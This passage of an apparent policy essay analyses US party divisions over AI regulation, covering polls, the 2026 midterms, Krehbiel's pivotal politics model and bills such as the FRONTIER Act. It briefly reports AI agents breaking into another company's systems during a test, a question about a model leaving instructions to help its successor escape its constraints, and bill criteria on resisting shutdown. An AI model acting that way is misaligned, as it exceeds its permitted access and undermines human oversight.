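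The experiment measured opinions immediately after a short reading, whereas outside a survey people hear about an issue many times from many sources. The parties' positions on drilling and immigration were also familiar, while their positions on AI are newer and less clear. Party cues might therefore work less well for AI, or they might work better because people who know little about a subject have little else to rely on.

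*Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) argues that when people read about polarisation among ordinary citizens, they moderate their own positions because they dislike seeing the public so divided, but they also come to dislike the other party more. Stories about a public deeply divided over AI could therefore bring voters closer to agreement on a testing rule while making them less willing to let the other party pass one.

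### How members of Congress divide

For the NOTUS database, published in June 2026, the journalist Anusha Mathur collected public statements and AI bills from as many members of Congress as she could. She found enough material to classify 256 of the 535 members as generally positive about AI, generally critical of it, or mixed. (Her party totals of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255.) Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% were critical, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% were positive.

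Mathur calls her method inherently subjective. She cites Senator Mike Lee's article calling for easier permits for AI infrastructure as an example of a positive view, while a member who sponsored a bill to protect state AI laws would probably count as critical. These are different subjects, and a senator could want both faster construction and compulsory tests for frontier models. The senator's classification would then depend on which subject she had talked about. Because the database measures general attitudes, it is a poor guide to how members would vote on a particular rule. None of the Republicans Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation, and in 2025 nearly every Republican senator had joined the Democrats in a 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws.

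The figures also leave out more than half of Congress. Members who have said little about AI may hold weaker views than members who have written bills about it. If so, the figures make the parties look more divided than they are.

Mathur emailed every member to ask whether she had classified them correctly. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Worried Democratic press officers began calling and writing almost immediately to say that "critical" was too simple a label for a member who also valued innovation. Dave Min of California had told a roundtable that he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not think properly about AI. After Mathur's email, he sent a statement that both praised the innovation and listed concerns, and she moved him to the mixed group.

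Her first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, about 9% of the 134. Without these changes, nearly 70% of Democrats would have been classed as critical, almost exactly mirroring the Republicans. Only one Democrat she had classed as positive objected. One Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was very positive, not mixed.

Some of the Democrats may have been correcting a real mistake, since a person can fear job losses and still welcome new medicines. But press officers also protect their members' image, so a reply to a label is weaker evidence of a member's views than an earlier statement made for another purpose. The objections do show that Republicans were comfortable being known as supporters of AI, while many Democrats did not want to be known as its opponents. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, pointed to the industry's spending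 on the election. Other Democrats worried about China, or wanted to protect consumers without holding companies back.

All this was before the Hugging Face attack, the September debate and the election campaign. Members' positions may well have changed since, particularly on data centres.

### What voters think

Voters disagree about AI much less than their representatives do, though how much they disagree depends on the question. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). It also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas, including AI regulation.

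*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports two Pew Research Center surveys, one about concern over AI and the other about trust in government to regulate it. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first, and whether America should coordinate with other countries. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), an article by survey researchers, draws on their August 2026 poll of 1,000 adults.

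| View | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | Balara | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop | 36% | 54% | 18 |
| The US should coordinate with other countries | Balara | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
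| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Oppose a data centre in their community | Talking Points Memo | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 73% | 8% | 65 |

Republicans and Democrats have similar views of AI itself. They differ more when a question mentions the government, and far more when it names two politicians. Data centres are an exception, because they are part of the technology but opinion on them still differs by 24 points between the parties' supporters. By August, however, Trump was defending data centres and many Democrats were campaigning against them.

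The 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. On immigration, inflation and the economy the gaps were 75 or 76 points. The Annenberg researchers therefore describe AI as relatively unpolarised, which is fair, but 65 points is still a huge difference. Most respondents were probably just saying which politician they preferred. But 24% thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same on AI, more than on any other subject. Among each party's supporters the figure was 22%, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. These respondents resemble the Americans of 1960 who saw no difference between the parties on race, although that question was about parties rather than candidates.

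Even answers to the question about regulation partly reflect approval of whoever is in power. Republicans controlled the White House and Congress in early 2026, so a Democrat could say "too little" out of dislike for Trump. The 53% of Republicans who gave the same answer were criticising a government run by their own party, so their answer is stronger evidence of a real demand for rules. Similarly, the Pew survey found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, while Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union.

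Dislike of the president cannot explain the whole difference between the parties, because the difference also existed under a Democratic president. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and about 500 more in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The gap halved from 32 points to 16, which shows that party differences over AI can shrink. Officials of both parties expected similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what government should do, which looks like an ordinary difference in how much regulation people want.

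Concern about AI has recently moved in opposite directions in the two parties. In the Pew surveys, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025. These changes left the parties equally concerned in June 2025, but the agreement was temporary if the trends continued.

Republicans and Democrats have also moved apart in their opinions of AI companies. In the Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of well-known American brands, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). In the same poll, 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, so the newspaper exaggerates when it says that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of AI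 companies.

Anthropic had a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in the year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not allow them to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Perhaps people judge an AI company partly by its relationship with the president. But the poll did not include Anthropic before 2026, so it cannot show whether the dispute changed anyone's opinion.

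By October, a CNBC poll had found that nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% wanted a pause (Political Wire, *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash*, 2026). Johnson had rejected a moratorium the month before, so these voters may have been following their leaders, but they may equally have held that view already.

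### AI in the 2026 elections

After the Democrats won in November, campaigners attributed the victory partly to opposition to data centres. Exit polls seem to support this. Nazzaro and Frazin (2026), in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% of voters told NBC News that data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one.

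Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, got a very different result. Its chief executive, Brent Buchanan, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The wording of the questions may explain the difference. In the NBC poll, voters could call data centres a major factor and say the same about prices, corruption and the war in Iran. If Cygnal asked for the main reason, as Buchanan's description suggests, voters would have had to choose one, and few would have chosen AI.

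Neither figure shows how many votes the issue changed, because people are poor judges of why they voted as they did. A lifelong Democrat who heard her candidate attack data centres every week might sincerely call the issue crucial, even though she would have voted for him anyway. Her party loyalty would then explain her answer. The August survey has the same weakness. Opponents of data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics, but some of them may have picked up the opinion from candidates they already liked. Campaign groups' figures need still more caution. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on the issue among voters in battleground areas. The poll was published by Climate Power,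 which had already opposed data centres.

The result also had more obvious causes. CBS News (2026) attributes it mainly to inflation, the economy and Trump's unpopularity. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters said they had wanted to express opposition to him. A better test of the effect of data centres would follow the same voters over time, or compare how the vote changed in otherwise similar places with and without proposed data centres.

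The local ballots offer firmer evidence about what voters wanted. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41 contests that affected data centres. According to Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions voted much the same way. Yet CBS News found that most Republicans who opposed a data centre near their homes voted for Republican candidates on the same day. Many of them apparently agreed with their Democratic neighbours about data centres but gave more weight to party and other issues when choosing between candidates. However, the communities that held such votes may not have been typical.

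Politicians still responded as opposition grew. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but he later announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Voters seem to have changed their position before he did, whereas Carmines and Stimson found that politicians moved first on race. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, won the election after saying that his pause existed in name only and promising a moratorium of her own.

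### What party conflict can add

Party conflict can also help public debate. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made the best-known argument for this in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), comparing politics to a fight with a crowd watching. The result often depends on whether the crowd joins in, so the winning side tries to keep the fight private and the losing side tries to draw in more people. Organised business interests usually do well when few people are involved. Parties that compete for votes have a reason to bring in everyone else, and they reduce a complicated subject to a choice that busy people can make.

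Party conflict can bring more scrutiny to claims about AI. At the 2023 Senate hearings, when both parties agreed that AI was promising and that America had to lead, senators seldom asked companies to justify their claims. Bennett's indexing theory also predicts that critics will get into the news more easily when powerful officials disagree. An opposition party that wants to embarrass the government has a reason to look for evidence that it missed a danger, and to publicise it. Bipartisanship can also suit the industry. Leading the Future, a political network supported by investors and a co-founder of OpenAI, launched with about $100 million and backed candidates from both parties in 2026.

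Schattschneider's argument works only if the parties offer voters a choice on the decisions that matter. In Texas they came close to doing so on data centres. But few candidates asked voters whether anyone should build superintelligence or how much risk would be acceptable, and a voter who wanted faster construction and stricter safety tests had no obvious party to support. Party conflict may bring more people into a debate, but the experiment by Druckman and his colleagues suggests that it may also make them less likely to change their minds when they hear a better argument. For AI, this trade-off seems acceptable while most people do not know that there are decisions to make. It stops being acceptable once the parties choose positions mainly to oppose each other.

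Polarisation does not rule out cooperation. *Congress as Problem Solver* (Curry and Lee, 2026) argues that the polarised Congress has underappreciated virtues and still produces policy by building consensus. Frances Lee, the second author, evidently does not think that party competition makes legislation impossible.

The dispute over AI also divides each party. Sanders and Bannon both want restrictions, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, is one of the industry's harshest critics, but their reasons differ. Sanders, who has sponsored a moratorium on data centres, says that AI is not inherently bad and that the question is who controls it and for what purpose. People who agree that companies have too much power may still disagree about whether a federal agency should have more, so this coalition could block a law more easily than it could write one.

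Disagreement within a party may be more useful in public debate. *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (Bolsen, Druckman and Cook), which reports a survey experiment on an energy law, found that the influence of party loyalty depended partly on who supported the law. Support that crossed party lines made a difference, but a bipartisan consensus did not. If that holds for AI, a Republican who hears Hawley argue with Johnson cannot just adopt the party's position and has more reason to listen to what each says. Bannon can reach some of the same voters, but he has no vote in Congress.

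## How a bill passes or stalls in Congress

Unlike Bannon, Hawley can vote for an AI bill, but some senators' votes matter much more than others'. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explains whose votes matter most in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). His model shows how a bill can fail even when most members of both chambers prefer it to existing law. The model also gives a rough idea of what the Congress that begins in January 2027 could pass.

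### The pivotal politics model

Krehbiel places every possible policy on a line. Each member has a favourite point and, given a choice between a bill and existing law, votes for whichever is closer to that point. For AI, the line could measure how strict federal rules are, from 0 (no rules for frontier developers) to 10 (a permanent ban on superintelligence). In this example, the senators are numbered from 1, who wants the strictest rules, to 100, who wants the loosest, and the president also wants very loose rules.

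Suppose the 100 senators are numbered in order, from the one who most favors strict rules to the one who least favors them. A bill that makes the rules stricter gains votes from senator 1 upwards, so it needs senator 60's support to reach the 60 votes required for cloture. If the president vetoes it, its supporters need 67 votes, which requires senator 67's support too. A bill that loosens the rules gains votes from senator 100 downwards. The president would sign it, so it needs only 60 votes, and its sponsors have to persuade senator 41.

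Now suppose that senator 41 wants a strictness of 7, senator 67 wants 3, and existing law is at 5. If somebody proposes 6, senator 67 and the 33 senators who want even looser rules will prefer existing law, and their 34 votes can sustain a veto even if the other 66 senators support the change. If somebody proposes 4, senator 41 and the 40 senators who want even stricter rules will prefer existing law, and their 41 votes can block cloture. The same reasoning applies to any existing policy between 3 and 7, which is why Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval.

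Policies outside the interval can change. If existing law is at 1 and senator 67 prefers 3, the senator will accept anything between 1 and 5, because it is closer to 3 than 1 is. Congress could then pass a fairly strict law over the president's veto. But if senator 67 is content with 1, the veto will hold. The lack of a federal law on frontier AI therefore does not by itself show that Congress is stuck, because that depends on whether senator 67 thinks the present rules are much too loose.

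The House has no filibuster, so the decisive votes there are the 218th, which completes a majority, and the 290th, which completes the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

### The Congress that begins in January 2027

Democrats reached 260 House seats on 3 December, when a recount in Minnesota confirmed a victory by just over 300 votes, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Reports from late November give 259. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are favoured to win both. Democrats and the independents who sit with them will have 56 Senate seats.

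| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| Cloture in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats are united. Finding four Republican senators does not seem impossible, since Hawley, Ted Cruz, Mike Rounds and John Thune, the majority leader until January, have all worked with Democrats on AI legislation. But they have worked on different bills, and Rounds's would only set up a commission to study how to help workers.

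Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, on the annual defence bill. Trump's view of a bill may therefore matter more than any senator's. AP reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry, but he has also spoken in favour of "kill switches" for dangerous systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. He might sign a narrow safety bill but not a broad one.

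Democratic unity is also doubtful. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) describes a party divided between a populist campaign against technology billionaires and a friendlier approach to innovation. Jeffries could lose 42 Democrats in the House and still pass a bill, but in the Senate every Democratic defection has to be offset by another Republican vote.

Krehbiel's model also leaves out parties, because it assumes members of Congress care only about policy. If Frances Lee is right about insecure majorities, a Republican who prefers a Democratic AI bill to existing law may vote against it to deny Democrats a success. The gridlock interval would then be wider than one calculated from members' opinions about AI alone.

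### When AI changes and the law does not

Opponents of a new law usually want to keep things as they are, and gridlock gives them that. With AI, however, a law's effects can change even when the law stays the same. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this kind of change "drift". In 2023, the lack of federal rules on autonomous agents permitted very little because the agents had few capabilities. By July 2026, agents could break into another company's systems, and there were still no federal rules on them.

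In Krehbiel's terms, existing policy drifts towards 0, meaning looser rules, without anybody voting for it. Those who want looser rules only have to block new bills. Drift can also end gridlock, because senator 67 may eventually find the rules too loose. But that might take a disaster, and if the disaster were irreversible, a new law would come too late.

New laws can also go out of date, or fail from the start to cover the cases they are meant for. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after certain incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But the bill covers systems that a company offers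 to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Only one of the dozens of bills in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe, had become law by August 2026. Trump signed that bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

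The Senate had approved an earlier version in December 2024, but the House did not take it up before that Congress ended, so the sponsors had to reintroduce the bill. The Senate then passed it by unanimous consent, which requires that no senator object. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, under rules that limit debate to 40 minutes. Victims told their stories at public events, some with Melania Trump, who campaigned for the bill. Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would remove lawful images to be safe, but few members took up the objection.

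In this case the pivots did not matter, because almost everyone thought existing law was too weak. The victims were identifiable, no large industry stood to lose much, and the president's wife supported the bill. None of this is true of a law on frontier models. Two other measures on similarly concrete harms have each passed one chamber. In January 2026, the Senate approved the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. In June, the House approved a package on children's online safety that includes rules for chatbots.

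### The attempts to ban state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as a small part of Trump's main budget bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill when she voted for it. Republicans chose this bill because the Senate can pass certain budget measures by a simple majority, without cloture. Every provision in such a measure has to affect federal spending or revenue, so senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. They later shortened it to five years.

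By then Republican governors, state officials and consumer groups had publicly objected to the moratorium, and senators worried about losing state laws on child safety and copyright. Supporters replied that companies needed freedom to innovate and keep up with China. On 1 July, after a compromise among Republicans collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz had led the campaign for it, but he voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. He and other Republican leaders soon tried again. *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that in November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was considering adding it to the annual defence bill. Congress treats this bill as "must-pass", and members attach other measures to it. Opponents of an attached measure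 must then accept it or vote against funding the military.

Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, called the moratorium a "poison pill" and promised to block it. The final bill left it out, and Trump turned to an executive order instead.

This episode is the best evidence that public debate can affect what Congress does about AI. The moratorium passed the House when few people had noticed it and failed in the Senate after many had. The Senate's procedures helped opponents by giving them time to organise. But the debate blocked a law, which takes far less agreement than passing one.

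### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, came closest of any bill to a general compromise on frontier AI. It dates from 23 July, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates it to June, but the sponsors had then released only a discussion draft under a different name.

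As introduced, the bill would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report incidents and undergo independent audits. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, a new official in the Commerce Department could license the auditors, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill goes much further than a voluntary accord, but the secretary is a member of the president's cabinet, so the use of this power would depend on who was president.

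Most of the argument has been about preemption. The June draft would have displaced state rules for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this preemption, warning that companies would use it to challenge state laws in court. One signatory, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, said at a panel in December that three years was "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

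The July bill narrowed the preemption. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers covering transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reporting, but would let them keep laws that protect children or regulate the people who use AI. On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

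If federal law gave a company 15 days to report a serious incident and California gave it three, the July bill could make federal law a ceiling, and the company might have to meet only the federal deadline. Under Trahan's outline, federal law would be a floor, and the company would also have to meet California's deadline. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued on the December panel that varying rules are especially costly for small businesses. That is a fair point about state AI laws in general, but it is weak here because the bill covers only developers of the very largest models. The problem with a floor is that somebody would have to decide which law was more protective if California required a faster report and federal law a fuller one.

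Trahan's rewrite would also add audits and disclosures for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She can do that in the House, where Democrats will not need Republican votes. In the Senate, four Republican votes would be harder to win without the bill's Republican author, and Trump's signature would be harder still to get. The rewrite could still be a sensible opening bid if she expects to make concessions later.

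The dispute also shows a limit of Krehbiel's model. Legislators are deciding both how strict federal rules should be and whether states may go further, and the model's single line cannot represent both issues. A second issue can make a deal easier. For example, Republicans might accept strict audits if Democrats accepted a federal ceiling on state rules. Lieu, who is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, seems to rule out that trade, since he says he would reject a federal ceiling. As caucus chair, he will be part of the House leadership in January.

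Most of this debate took place outside formal sessions of Congress, in drafts, letters, interviews and panels. The participants answered each other, and the sponsors changed their bill after the objections to the June draft. By early December, the House had not voted on it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, announced their bill to ban superintelligence. In mid-September, WLRN listed it as not yet formally introduced. Crowell & Moring wrote in November that the sponsors had introduced it in both chambers in September. Both accounts can be right if the sponsors introduced it in the second half of the month.

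Descriptions of Sanders's bill differ on what it would ban. WLRN quotes a summary from his office that defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that has enough power to dominate humans. This is a lower standard than the usual definition, which requires AI to exceed human performance. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might cover existing models, since OpenAI's agents have entered secured systems, but it might cover none of them if a model had to meet every criterion. Legislators would need to settle how many criteria a model must meet before they could debate what the bill does.

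Crowell & Moring also report that the bill would pause advanced AI development until Congress created a federal agency to protect the public. Companies can currently continue development when Congress fails to agree, but under the bill, gridlock would prolong the pause.

The bill has had plenty of attention outside Congress. In September Sanders invited members to a private briefing on AI risks, and Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, has based his own plan on the proposal. But Republicans controlled both chambers, and Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Democratic leaders could bring the bill to a vote from January, but it would still need support from Republicans who have shown no interest in a ban, and probably from some reluctant Democrats. The bill may have more influence on the debate over other AI regulation. Compulsory audits look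 moderate next to a permanent ban, although opponents can also use the ban to portray any regulation as extreme.

### Who controls the agenda

Krehbiel's model assumes that someone can always bring a proposal to a vote. The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that the majority party's leaders prevent votes on bills that most of their own party opposes, even if a majority of the chamber would vote for them. A bill can then fail without anyone having to vote against it or explain why.

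In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*), but he did not. Democrats had also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only Johnson could arrange that (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). They instead sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether one model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. The minority party cannot issue a subpoena to compel answers.

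Members can get around the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 of them sign. In 2025 a few Republicans joined Democrats to force a vote on the Jeffrey Epstein files this way. Signing is difficult for members of the majority because it means publicly defying their leaders.

In January, Jeffries is due to become Speaker and Democratic chairs will take over the committees, which will make votes and subpoenas on AI much more likely. But controlling the agenda does not guarantee a law. Thune led the Senate while he, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were revising a safety bill that he and Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023. Klobuchar said it would require developers to test their models with government experts. In mid-September, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that the Senate Commerce Committee's talks had OpenAI's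 support and could advance that week, but legislators were still circulating drafts in early December.

### The dispute over an AI committee

AI bills also have to pass through committees, which divide the subject among them. The Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls on chips, while the House Energy and Commerce Committee has the broadest jurisdiction of any committee that writes laws, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2026). Broad bills can go to many committees at once. In April 2026 Lieu introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 earlier proposals. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists seven House committees that received it, including Agriculture.

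Some members want a new committee that would consider AI as a whole. Obernolte proposed one for the House in early 2025 and told Axios (2025) that existing committees were resisting because they thought he wanted to take their jurisdiction. Democrats Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján asked for a Senate version in September 2026. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) quotes Luján as saying it would "complement, not displace" the existing committees.

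After the election, a proposed select committee on AI became an issue in the contest for Senate Democratic leader. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, withheld his endorsement while he pressed both candidates to create a committee. Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers. Chuck Schumer took no position, and Democrats re-elected him on 1 December. Sanders and Ron Wyden, who expect to chair committees, were noncommittal, and Cruz said taking AI away from committees like his made no sense. In October, Jeffries had not ruled out a select committee in the House, but by November incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it, according to Lau and colleagues.

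Chairs of existing committees have an obvious interest in protecting their influence, but they also have a reasonable argument against a new AI committee. Their staff know chips, energy or labour law, and a new committee would have to build its expertise from nothing. A committee that could write bills would make passing them easier, but existing chairs would resist it more. Congress is therefore more likely to create one that can only hold hearings. That would give the public one place to follow the debate but do less to help bills pass, because they would still go through the existing committees. Earlier working groups on AI made recommendations that did not lead to major laws. In 2024, for example, Schumer's group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years.

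### Campaign money

Companies and their critics also try to influence who sits in Congress. Leading the Future, the industry's political network, spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in 2026, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the network's largest donors. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, so money from the AI industry supports both sides.

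Replacing one member of the House has little effect on the votes that decide whether a bill passes. Campaign spending probably matters more as a warning, because a member who sees $8 million spent against one sponsor of an AI law may decide not to sponsor another. That effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the bills that members decide not to write out of fear.

Contributions may also buy access. In an experiment Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the request described the group's members as donors. Access affects which arguments members hear, though it does not prove influence over votes.

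Truthout reports that the five members of the House Democrats' AI commission received unusually large support from AI investors, executives and political groups. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, received $58,000 for her campaign and fundraising committee from the technology investor Ron Conway and his wife. She holds a safe seat and has long been sympathetic to the industry, so the donors may have been rewarding her views more than changing them. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that after the election more than 50 groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to give committee chairs only to members who refuse money from the industry's political groups. That would reduce one conflict of interest, but the groups also want chairs to oppose federal preemption of stronger state laws, which would exclude some members for their opinions.

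### Laws that both parties support

In *The Limits of Party* (2020), Curry and Lee find that most of the laws Congress enacts still have support from both parties, even in a polarised era. They traced the priorities of majority parties since the 1980s and found that the parties failed to enact about half of them and usually passed the rest with votes from the other side.

This finding is consistent with Krehbiel, who also tried to explain why winning majorities are usually large and bipartisan. If a law needs 60 senators and neither party has 60, almost every law that passes will have votes from both. The count also omits bills that never reached a vote, so a Congress that passed ten laws with broad support would look more cooperative than one that passed a hundred with some close votes.

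Two recent proposals suggest where Congress could cooperate on AI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on building permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Johnson and Jeffries have both supported adding restrictions on chip exports to this year's defence bill. One version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and prevent Chinese companies from using them remotely.

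The defence bill may well be the quickest way to pass an AI law, but it is poorly suited to public debate. Leaders negotiate the final text largely in private, and members then vote on a huge package of which the chip rules are a small part. Members can discuss the rules beforehand in hearings on the separate chip bills. But voters will find it hard to infer their representative's view on chips from a vote on the whole defence bill.

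## Who decides while the legislature waits

AI systems can change a great deal in the time Congress takes to pass a law. METR estimates how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a two-year Congress, a 64-fold increase. Models that could do an hour's work when the Congress began would be able to do 64 hours' work, or eight full working days, when it ended.

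The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | 256-fold |
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold |
| 7 months | 3.4 | about 11-fold |
| 12 months | 2 | 4-fold |

All these figures are extrapolations. METR considers its recent measurements unreliable at the top of the range, so it is hard to tell whether the newest models still follow the trend. A model that can work 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as useful or as dangerous. But even an 11-fold rise could leave legislators voting on a bill written with much weaker systems in mind.

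While the legislature waits, other people make decisions about AI. They differ in whose views they hear, whether they publish their reasons, and who can reverse their decisions.

### Companies

Frontier developers write safety policies that list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The policies set thresholds at which the company promises stronger safeguards, and its executives usually decide whether a model has crossed one. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since one company's restraint may achieve little if its rivals show none, but it also means competition can weaken a threshold that nobody outside the company helped set.

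A chief executive can pause a training run in an afternoon, without needing 60 votes in the Senate, and can restart it just as quickly. Outsiders may not know what the pause covers. A company that stopped training its largest model but kept running experiments for the next one could truthfully announce a pause even though little had changed.

Companies listen to employees, investors, customers and some outside testers, but they choose whom to consult and how much of their reasoning to publish. A court can force them to explain more. On 15 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Three days earlier, Scripps News' *Advocacy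 groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) had reported another suit against AI companies.

A judge hears both sides and gives public reasons, which is more than a company has to do. But a judge has to decide whether a company broke existing law, which is a different question from whether anyone should build superintelligence. Most of the people affected by that second question are not parties to either case.

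### The president

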